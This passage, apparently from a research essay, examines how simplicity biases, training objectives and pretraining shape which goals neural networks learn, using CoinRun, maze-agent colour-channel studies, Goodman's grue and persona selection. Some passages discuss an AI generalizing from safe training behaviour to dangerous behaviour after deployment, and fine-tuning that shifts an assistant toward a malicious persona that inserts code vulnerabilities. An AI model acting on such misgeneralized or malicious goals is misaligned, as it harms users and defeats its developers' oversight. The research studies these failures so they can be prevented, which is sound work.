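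In image classification, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very similar to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. This suggests that decades of trial and error on image tasks have produced networks whose bias suits those tasks.

The results were different when the networks had to predict each image's class number as a quantity, such as a value near 7 for a picture of a seven. On the same images, the learned activation functions now gave clearly better accuracy, and the trained networks computed more complex functions. Teney and colleagues measured complexity here by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs.

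Tabular data often contains variables such as the day of the week, where a small change in the input can abruptly change the right answer. On 16 datasets of this type, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, a single activation function learned for all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

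The experiment closest to CoinRun used pictures made of two tiles, one showing a handwritten digit and the other a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, both tiles indicated the correct label. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues could make networks rely more on either tile by changing only the activation function. But with enough further training, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler tile.

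The tile experiment shows that the same ambiguous training data can lead to different generalizations under different architectures, so someone inferring a network's goals can't assume one simplicity bias for all networks. The researchers learned each activation function using validation pictures in which only the desired tile was informative, so the function carried information about which tile they wanted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that activation functions resolve the ambiguity on their own. The researchers also tested only simple networks without convolutional or attention layers. In one image dataset, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy depending on their activation function, so complexity captures only part of the bias.

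### How the amount of data changes the choice

Even when the recipe's other ingredients stay the same, a network may rely on different features depending on how much data it gets. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by comparing learning to sending a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender first transmits a rule p for predicting labels, and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the exact labels. The total length of this two-part code is

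L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the sum runs over all images x and their labels y. The sender pays for the rule once, but the cost of the labels grows with N.

Suppose a task has two possible labels and two candidate rules. A rule based on colour takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a rule based on shape takes 300 bits and is always right. Encoding each label then takes an average of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits under the colour rule and no bits under the shape rule.

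| Number of images | Total with the colour rule | Total with the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 bits | 300 bits |
| 500 | 254 bits | 300 bits |
| 1,000 | 489 bits | 300 bits |

The shape rule gives the shorter total description after 280/0.469 ≈ 597 images. If the colour rule were right 98% of the time, this would take about 1,980 images. If the colour rule were always right, it would never happen, because extra images would not offset the shape rule's greater length.

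The original CoinRun levels resemble this last case. Going right gets the coin in every one of them, so if coin-seeking takes longer to describe, adding more such levels wouldn't make a compressor switch to it. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, going right no longer got it every time, which counts in favour of coin-seeking. The comparison is loose because a reinforcement learner doesn't receive a list of correct actions, but the calculation helps explain why the variety of training levels might matter more than their number.

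Marty and colleagues tested the account on MNIST digits. They trained networks to judge whether a digit was less or greater than five. Each digit also had a colour that often went with the right answer, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. To estimate L(p) for one feature, they shuffled the others so that only this feature was informative, and trained networks on increasingly large samples. They then added up how much worse the networks trained on smaller samples predicted new labels than the network trained on the largest. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

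From these separate measurements, the researchers calculated how much data it should take for networks to switch from one rule to another. They then trained networks on all the features together and found the amount of data at which the feature the networks relied on most changed. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks shifted more gradually than the theory implies, since they could use both features to some extent near the switching point.

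More data did not always lead to better generalization. In one setting, watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but only in the training environments, and exploiting them required learning many different patterns. Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. When there were more watermark patterns, networks needed more data before they switched.

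This method appeals to an attributor because they can measure each feature on its own and use the results to predict which one the network will favour when both are present. But the attributor has to think of the right features first, and the theory assumes that no two candidate rules share a feature.

### From simple functions to simple goals

So far the evidence has been about functions, and an attributor wants to ascribe goals. A conjecture from 2022 connects the two. It holds that an agent will by default adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because simpler goals take up more of parameter space. On this view, the CoinRun agent went to the end of the level because a network needs less machinery for that than for finding a coin. The argument has three premises:

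1. Simple goals allow simple policies, while complex goals require complex ones.
2. A simple policy constrains fewer parameters, so a larger region of parameter space implements it.
3. Gradient descent is more likely to end up in a larger region.

The link between simple goals and simple policies has the least support. Winning at chess is a simple goal, and a short program could in principle pursue it perfectly by searching through every continuation. But no network of realistic size could complete that search in the time it has to choose a move. It would need many learned patterns instead, so its policy could be very complex even though the goal is simple. A complex goal can also be achieved by a simple policy. For example, a goal might assign carefully specified values to hundreds of objects that all happen to lie at the right-hand end of a game level. Describing that goal would take pages,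 but a policy of going right would achieve it.

The premise is more plausible when two policies share the same planning machinery and differ only in their goals. In that case, the policies differ in length by roughly as much as the goals do. Whether a trained network contains a planner that could serve different goals is an empirical question, and the experiments with random parameters don't resolve it.

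There is much better evidence that simple functions occupy more of parameter space, although the original argument for this needs correcting. A function's share of the space depends on how much each parameter can vary without changing the function. If a function requires one parameter to lie within a particular tenth of its range, it occupies a tenth of the space, and if it requires two parameters to do so, it occupies a hundredth. The original argument instead fixes parameters exactly. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, but both have zero volume, so a random draw would hit neither. Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the shares directly from random draws. Their results support the premise for small networks that compute binary functions and, less directly, for image classifiers. They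 also show that it depends on the activation function and the initial weights.

Even so, a simple *goal* doesn't necessarily have a larger volume just because each simple policy does. Many policies can count as pursuing the same goal, since agents that all seek the coin may take different routes or avoid obstacles differently. A goal's volume is the sum of the volumes of these policies. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), that a single policy of 50 bits pursues one goal, and that 1,024 policies of 60 bits pursue another. Each of the longer policies is 1,024 times less probable than the short one, but the two goals are equally probable. The same cancellation made the distribution over complexity nearly flat at σ_w = 1. The conjecture therefore needs an estimate of how many policies pursue each goal, which the argument from free parameters doesn't provide.

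The evidence is mixed on whether training ends up in regions in proportion to their size. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with random sampling of networks that fit the training data, using image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. In one network, gradient descent was 30 percentage points more accurate on new digits than random sampling after training on 30 images, but only 13.5 points more accurate after training on 600. A critic of the conjecture suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the size of the region where it ends up.

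### Evidence from agents

Most of these measurements come from supervised classification, where the network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and they are harder to repeat in reinforcement learning. *SimBa* (2024) points out that an agent's data change continually during training, which makes it difficult to compare the complexity of the functions that different architectures eventually learn. It therefore scores an architecture by the average of 1/c over random initial parameters, where c is the complexity of the function the untrained network computes. It assumes, based on earlier studies including that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, that networks which start out simpler also end up simpler. The score compares architectures and does not predict which of two goals an agent will learn.

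In one environment that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent moved from a simpler policy to a more complex one. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It first learned to chop trees regardless of how many remained, and only later to stop when six or fewer were left. This informal example fits a simplicity bias combined with growing evidence about reward. But the two policies didn't earn the same reward in the long run, so the example gives little evidence about how a learner chooses between goals that fit training equally well.

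The training objective can also affect that choice. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the usual objective of maximizing average reward over the training levels with one that minimizes the agent's worst expected regret, its shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper proves that an agent that approximately meets the first objective may still pursue an unintended goal in new levels, while one that approximately meets the second will not. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were also more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the architecture's prior alone would miss this difference.

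Brown and Young come closer to testing what the conjecture predicts about agents, though they measured neither the complexity of goals nor the volume of parameter space. They trained some maze agents to reach one object and then, in a second stage, to reach another. After the second stage, these agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. The size of the final region can't explain this difference by itself, because the region is the same whichever way the agent gets there. But order had a fairly small influence overall, since a model that ignored it predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it.

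The better of these models treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its features, and simulates how training on a given object would raise them. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. An attributor needs this kind of forecast from a training recipe, and the model makes it without using volume or description length. Brown and Young trained only one agent per recipe, so they could not measure how much the outcome varies from seed to seed.

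The finding that shape had more influence than colour on which objects the agents went for also creates a difficulty for the conjecture. A program can read an object's colour from a single pixel but needs several to recognize its shape, so by that count colour is the simpler feature to pursue.

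## Simple for the network and simple for the observer

Counting pixels makes colour simpler than shape only because we assume that a program can read a pixel's colour in one step. A program given a list of outlines instead of pixels could read an object's shape in one step, but would need extra work to recover its colour. How simple a goal is therefore depends on the language used to describe it, and a goal with a short description in the attributor's language may not be easy for the network to learn.

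### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration of this dependence, which he called the new riddle of induction. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined on or after that date.

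Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial. He introduced *bleen*, which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a date. The length of the definitions can't settle which words are more natural, since each pair is short in its own language.

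*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) adapts the riddle to AI safety. Suppose training rewards safe responses, and some condition E holds throughout training but fails once people use the system. A response is "saferous" if E holds and it is safe, or if E fails and it is dangerous. Every safe response in training was also saferous, so the same training can equally well be described as rewarding saferous responses.

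They also give an arithmetical example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another, with arithmetic wrapping around at 19 as it does at 12 on a clock. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 2.9 × 10²⁰ functions fit these observations, including

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

The added product in f₂ is zero at all three observed points, so f₁ and f₂ agree there, but for an input of 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Most people would choose f₁. Since f₁ belongs to the family a₁x + a₀, two numbers specify it. But two numbers also specify f₂ in a language whose expressions all have the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each family contains 361 functions, and neither contains the other's candidate. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that without an existing preference for f₁, the situation is formally symmetric, even though the second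 family looks tailored to the observations.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The *invariance theorem* of algorithmic information theory limits how much an object's Kolmogorov complexity can differ between two programming languages. Let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for x in languages A and B, both of which can express any computation. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

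|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because an interpreter for B written in A, followed by the shortest program for x in B, is a program for x in A. So K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

This guarantee is strong for long objects. If c is 1,000 bits and x takes ten million bits to describe, the languages disagree by at most about 0.01%. But Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order of the choices matters. If we pick x before the languages, the difference can be as large as we like, because a language can have a very short built-in command for any object.

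Goals usually have short descriptions, so the constant can reverse their ranking. Suppose "go right" takes 20 bits in language A and "get the coin" takes 30, and the lengths are reversed in language B. This is consistent with the theorem, because real interpreters are far longer than 10 bits. An attributor who halves a goal's probability for every extra bit will favour "go right" by 1,024 to 1 when using A, and "get the coin" by the same ratio when using B.

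### The agents trained to reach a yellow line

In a maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent seemed to generalize by colour. A later version of the experiment used a yellow line as the goal. The agent in that version generally chose a yellow gem over a red line, but it turned out to be misleading to describe it as caring more about colour than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the agent. In the largest mazes, this made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth. An agent might therefore choose the gem because it couldn't see the line. They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. Training an agent took about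 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over ten million episodes. The first agent they trained also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

They then trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which affected the initial weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random took 96, so the researchers could tell from the length of an episode whether an agent was still competent. Because an agent heading for one object ran into the other by accident about 20% of the time, they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

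Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several competent agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less competent. If the agents simply valued yellow more than the shape of a line, it shouldn't have mattered whether the line was red or green.

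Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how computers store images. An agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue channel, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using only the red or only the green channel. The table shows what an agent would choose on a black background under each of four simple rules that all succeed in training.

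| Rule | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go for yellow things | Gem | Gem | No prediction |
| Go for lines | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| Follow the red channel | No preference | Gem | Red line |
| Follow the green channel | Gem | No preference | Green line |

The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines gave such different results, so they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. The two lines then gave much more similar results against the yellow gem. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

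This choice also made the explanation testable. If the explanation is right, the agents that most prefer the green line to the red line should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because a red line is invisible in the green channel. In a regression over the agents, preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). "Go for yellow things" makes the same prediction for every agent, so it accounts for none of this variation.

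Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which fits neither of the channel rules. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to recognize lines and, less strongly, to favour green. Shape may have mattered to other agents too. Many agents in the textured mazes preferred the green line to the yellow gem, and an agent that used only the green channel could tell the two apart only by shape.

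The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red channel contained the line. They expected this to prevent goal misgeneralization, since the agents had no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents pursued the line and half pursued the gem, and the researchers don't know why.

They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and testing them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were of a single pure colour, but strongly favoured purple lines. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes is unlikely to be noise, although some oddities will appear by chance in this many results, and the researchers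 dismiss one agent's apparently circular preferences as a statistical artefact. If one agent in 512 behaves in a certain way, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 100 agents will include none that do.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. They expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape, and they note that real images rarely contain such pure colours. The study is therefore good evidence that "prefers colour to shape" was a poor description of many of these agents, but it provides little evidence about larger networks trained on varied images.

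### Discovering the network's features

"Wants yellow things" is a short description for people because they see yellow as a single colour and have no conscious access to separate red, green and blue signals. For these networks, yellow is a combination of values in three grids, and one grid may be enough to find the goal. "Follows the green channel" is slightly longer and wouldn't occur to most people, but it predicts many of the agents better. An attributor who assigned prior probabilities by the length of English descriptions would favour "wants yellow things" even for those agents.

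A matched prior therefore has to cover generalizations stated in terms of the features the network uses, and the attributor has to discover those features. Testing only the yellow gem against the red line would not have revealed the role of the channels, because "go for yellow things" and "follow the green channel" both predict that the network will choose the gem. The researchers found the difference by changing the line's colour, which a person might have thought irrelevant.

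Brown and Young offer a more systematic way to measure which features matter. Their model of how maze agents acquire preferences includes a matrix S, which they fit to the agents' behaviour. Suppose an agent starts with no preferences and then trains on a goal object whose features are listed in the vector g. According to the model, another object with features h will have a value, relative to the goal object, of approximately

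(h · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg).

The matrix SSᵀ measures how similar two objects are in their effect on the network's preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a shared shape a weight of 4 and a shared colour a weight of 1, with no other effects. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has a value of 4/5 and a red ring a value of 1/5. Someone who considered the blue cross and the red ring equally similar to the red cross would have expected equal values.

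The fitted matrix also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young observed this in their agents and call it "feature confusion". Their model predicted preferences better when it included such effects than when it treated each feature separately. But the researchers chose its ten features (four colours and six shapes). Feature confusion suggests that the network divides objects up differently, and an attributor can't assume that a feature missing from the list, such as a colour channel, doesn't affect the network's preferences.

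Brown and Young's study used different objects and a different network from the colour-channel experiment, so it is not a replication. It also had only one agent per recipe, so it can't show whether agents from the same recipe rely on different channels. Brown and Young attribute the greater influence of shape to the biases of convolutional networks. Black influenced preferences less than any other colour, and the maze walls were also black, so a colour's influence may depend on how the rest of the maze looks.

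### The circularity objection

If simplicity depends on the network's own features, the claim that "the network learned the goal that was simplest for it" may be circular. An observer could see which goal the network learned and then call that goal the simplest.

Sterkenburg gives the mathematical basis for this objection. Any probability distribution corresponds to a way of measuring description length, in which an outcome of probability p gets a code of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. The three outcomes of the invented CoinRun recipe have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, so their code lengths are 1, 2 and 5 bits, and the codes could be 0, 10 and 11000. In this language, "go right" is the simplest goal. If the recipe had produced coin-seekers 70% of the time, "get the coin" would have received the one-bit code. It would be true in both cases that the recipe favours simple goals, so that statement,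 like a utility function made to fit whatever an agent does, couldn't help anyone predict which goal the recipe would produce.

The objection also applies to comparisons between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts by combining all possible programs and giving more weight to shorter ones. Each universal language defines its own version of the method, and two versions can fail to converge on the same predictions for some sequences of data. Sterkenburg argues that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of language and limits on computation. Saying that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't distinguish the network from any other learner.

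The claim that networks are biased toward simplicity isn't empty if the measure of complexity is chosen independently of what the network does. Mingard and colleagues chose their compression-based measure this way, so they could have failed to find a simplicity bias. Sterkenburg accepts that their finding is interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating this particular bias as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. He thinks the next step is to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

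I find this reply convincing for functions, but an attributor needs a similar test for goals.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured each maze agent's preference between a red and a green line, then used that preference in a regression to account for a different choice. The relationship could have been close to zero, a risk they would not have taken if they had decided after the test that an agent "found the gem simpler".

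Even a well-chosen measure of complexity may not determine which rule an agent has learned. On a black background, the red-channel rule and the green-channel rule are about equally complex by any reasonable standard, and the agents divided roughly evenly between the red and green lines. A simplicity bias might explain why an agent relies on one channel instead of combining several, but an attributor can't use it to predict which channel a particular agent will use. The attributor can assign each rule a probability of about one half, or test the agent.

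### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues defend universal induction but concede that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. They argue that a learner can't determine from experience alone which bias to adopt, because even someone who has seen a thousand learning problems needs a bias to predict what the next one will be like. They propose replacing simplicity with *accessibility*, which depends on the information someone already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with internet access can retrieve it with a short command.

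In their formal version, a universal computer can look up any background information contained in a string q. The predictor M^q gives a sequence of data x the probability that a randomly generated program, with access to q, will produce output beginning with x. Short programs carry the most weight because random generation is more likely to produce them. For any rival predictor with code p, they prove that

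loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant,

where loss means total log loss and I_q(p : x) is the information that p provides about x beyond what q already provides. A rival can therefore do much better than M^q only if its code already contains information about the answers. They also prove that a short program can't be expected to create such information, even if it uses random numbers. This gives them an answer to the problem of language choice. Someone who has a more suitable language can include an interpreter for it in q, and a short pointer is then enough to use it.

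If an attributor knows the training recipe, so that q contains the training code and data, then a short program can run the recipe with random seeds and count the outcomes. M^q therefore can't do much worse over time than an attributor who uses the matched prior, and nobody has to decide in advance which goals are simple.

However, the guarantee is too loose to help much when there are only a few forecasts. In the CoinRun example, the attributor who was confident in the coin lost 2.2 bits more per agent than the matched attributor. If the pointer and the constant total 200 bits, the bound would allow M^q to do that badly on about 90 agents in a row. The theorem also applies only to log loss, and no computer can calculate M^q exactly. Sterkenburg objects that any approximation a computer can run loses the universal guarantee, and that the theory doesn't show which approximations work better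 in the short term. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that modern networks have roughly this kind of bias, but acknowledge that it remains open whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

They suggest using M^q as a standard for judging apparent mistakes. Some image classifiers distinguish water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake from the same data, the problem is the information available, not the learning algorithm. Similarly, nothing in training on the yellow-line mazes indicated whether the designers cared about the colour, the shape or the value in one channel. A person who expects the agent to look for yellow lines is relying on information that the agent never received.

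## How training and pretraining decide among the fitting functions

An attributor who has found the features a network uses still has to predict which rule a training run will produce, among those that fit the data. If gradient descent only picked at random among the parameter settings that fit, the prior at initialization would be enough to predict the rule, and the attributor could ignore the optimizer, the learning rate and the order of the data.

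### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Mingard tested this idea by training the same network a million times from different starting points. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. Mingard counted two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible ways to label those images.

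Drawing parameters at random would almost never produce a network that fits 10,000 images. Mingard therefore replaced random sampling with a million draws from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that closely approximates the functions computed by randomly initialized networks with very wide layers. The draws were restricted to agree with the training data.

The two procedures gave very similar results. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of both the training runs and the random draws. Their frequencies under the two procedures typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard found similar agreement for several other optimizers, for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews.

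This match provides limited support for inferring an agent's goals. A factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it is the difference between a training recipe that yields "go right" in 7% of runs and one that yields it in 70%. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so the runs differed mainly in which few difficult digits they got wrong. Two agents with different goals would differ systematically across every level where the coin has been moved, and this experiment had no inputs that could reveal such a difference.

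The comparison also depends on the network's width. In the Gaussian-process limit, a network fits the data by recombining features that its random initial parameters already compute. Many networks also do *feature learning*, in which their hidden layers come to respond to new features that suit the task. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) changes the original paper's answer to the question in its title from "Well, almost" to "Depends on the neural network". Mingard finds that stochastic optimizers approximate Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features.

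The breakdown matters for goals because an agent that comes to recognize coins in raw pixels has learned a feature. The thesis also gives an example in which training strengthens the initial bias. It uses a simplified network whose functions correspond to logical formulas. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the parameters during training, increases this network's preference for short formulas. An attributor who knew only the initial distribution would underestimate that preference.

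### Wide and degenerate regions

Gradient descent might resemble random sampling partly because both favour large regions of parameter space. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes the mechanism. Let C(ω) be the total loss at parameter setting ω, which is the error on the training data plus any penalty on large parameters. Bayesian sampling gives ω a probability proportional to e^(−C(ω)). The probability of landing near a minimum is the sum of these values over the surrounding region, so a wide minimum is more probable than a narrow one of equal depth. A minimum twice as wide in each of ten directions is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable.

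Some minima, called *degenerate*, are wider still because the loss hardly rises in certain directions. Suppose training can end with a loss up to 0.0001 above the minimum. If the loss rises as x² along some direction, x can vary between −0.01 and 0.01. If it rises as x⁴, x can vary between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as large. If the loss rises as x⁴ rather than x² in ten independent directions, the region's volume is ten billion times as large.

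Degeneracy is one way simple functions can occupy large regions of parameter space. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero has little effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take almost any value. A function that needs only a few of the network's units therefore leaves the parameters of the other units largely free.

Whether gradient descent samples in this way depends on its noise, which comes from training on small random batches of data. *A Bayesian Perspective* compares the process to a particle rolling downhill while being randomly kicked. If the kicks were equally strong in every direction and at every point, the particle would spend time in each region roughly in proportion to the probability above, at a "temperature" set by the strength of the noise. Real training may not meet this condition, and a short run may end in the first adequate region it reaches.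 The order of training can then matter, as it did for some of Brown and Young's maze agents.

### One recipe, several functions

A recipe can strongly favour some functions and still yield others. Machine-learning researchers call a recipe *underspecified* if its runs produce networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, the maze agents all came from one recipe and nearly all of them could find the yellow line, but they relied on different colour channels. The digit networks also differed, but only in small ways. How much a recipe's networks vary therefore depends on what the attributor wants to predict, and their accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor guide to that variation.

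Theories of training can miss part of this variation. Mingard also compared the digit networks with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with an extremely small learning rate. Ten million samples from the approximation did not include the functions that about a third of actual training runs produced, so an attributor who used those samples as a forecast would have given those functions no probability.

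### Changing the training objective

The training objective can also change which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies agents that could learn either an intended goal or a substitute goal. In most training levels, the best way to pursue the substitute is also a best way to pursue the intended goal. In *distinguishing* levels, pursuing the substitute can reduce the intended reward by more than an amount C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, with the total reward in each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

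Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, but in practice it stops within some ε of the best possible average. By the paper's first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard in training but afterwards pursues the substitute goal perfectly and falls short of the best intended reward by more than βC. A policy that always pursues the substitute meets the training standard because it loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. For example, if 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average.

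The alternative objective lets an adversary choose the levels. Training then seeks a policy whose regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, is small even on the levels where it does worst. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can show it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the best solution to this problem will, after training, earn within ε of the best intended reward on any mixture of the available levels. This follows because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.

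The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. The table shows how large the share of distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Task | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
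| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner task, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour at 1%. The most advanced method, which edited existing levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly, succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested. But exact regret is rarely available outside toy problems. When the same method estimated regret from the best score so far in each level, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task, because high scores in the distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance.

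The theorems describe which policies an objective allows, and the paper explicitly does not model inductive bias. Much of the practical benefit of regret-based training comes from changing the data. The adversary showed the agent a higher proportion of levels that distinguish the two goals than the original generator did, so the goals no longer fit the training experience equally well. When there were no such levels to start with, regret-based training helped only if editing could create some. An attributor therefore needs to know which levels the agent trained on, as well as how the designers originally generated levels.

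### Pretraining as a prior

A large language model is first *pretrained* to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then *fine-tune* it, adjusting its parameters on a much smaller set of examples, to turn it into an assistant or prepare it for a particular task. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned many features, so the pretrained network supplies most of the bias that determines how the model generalizes from the new examples.

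In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed an *inductive bias probe* to measure this bias, treating the pretrained network as a learning algorithm. They fine-tune the network many times, each time on a small artificial dataset, and examine how it extends that dataset to new inputs.

The board game Othello gives an example. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so someone who thinks in terms of boards would treat those sequences alike. The probe assigns each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled sequences, and asks it to label others. Two numbers summarize the results over many datasets:

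- the probability that the network gives two sequences the same label when they lead to the same board;
- the probability that it gives them different labels when they lead to different boards.

Both measures need to be high, because a network that gives every sequence the same label scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks generalized based more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself. They also trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which part of the data they used.

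These networks learned from moves or coordinates alone, so we can't infer from the results how a model pretrained on human writing will generalize. But the results show that success in pretraining is weak evidence about which concepts a network will rely on later. Someone who expected the orbit network to apply Newton's laws to its new task would have wrongly assumed that it had a human's prior.

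### The persona selection model

Human writing often describes people with goals, and a network needs to keep track of these people and their goals to predict the text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argues that pretrained language models learn to simulate a wide range of characters, or *personas*, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which the essay calls the Assistant. The essay credits the general idea to earlier writers.

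This view implies a rule for predicting how fine-tuning will generalize. Training on a response y to a prompt x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. In Bayesian terms, each example multiplies the odds of character A over character B by P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds are initially 10,000 to 1 against the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant inserts a vulnerability into half of its programs without being asked, and a careful one does so by accident in one program in a thousand. Each insecure program therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 500, and two of them bring the odds to 25 to 1 in favour. If the prompt explicitly requests insecure code for a legitimate purpose, both kinds of assistant write it nearly every time, so the odds hardly change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning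 to explain *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add such a request to the training prompts and the broader bad behaviour no longer appears.

Other evidence comes from training on statements instead of examples. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the fine-tuning included no demonstrations of this. There is also evidence inside the networks, where many of the features found in pretrained models keep similar meanings after later training. In one study, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later model.

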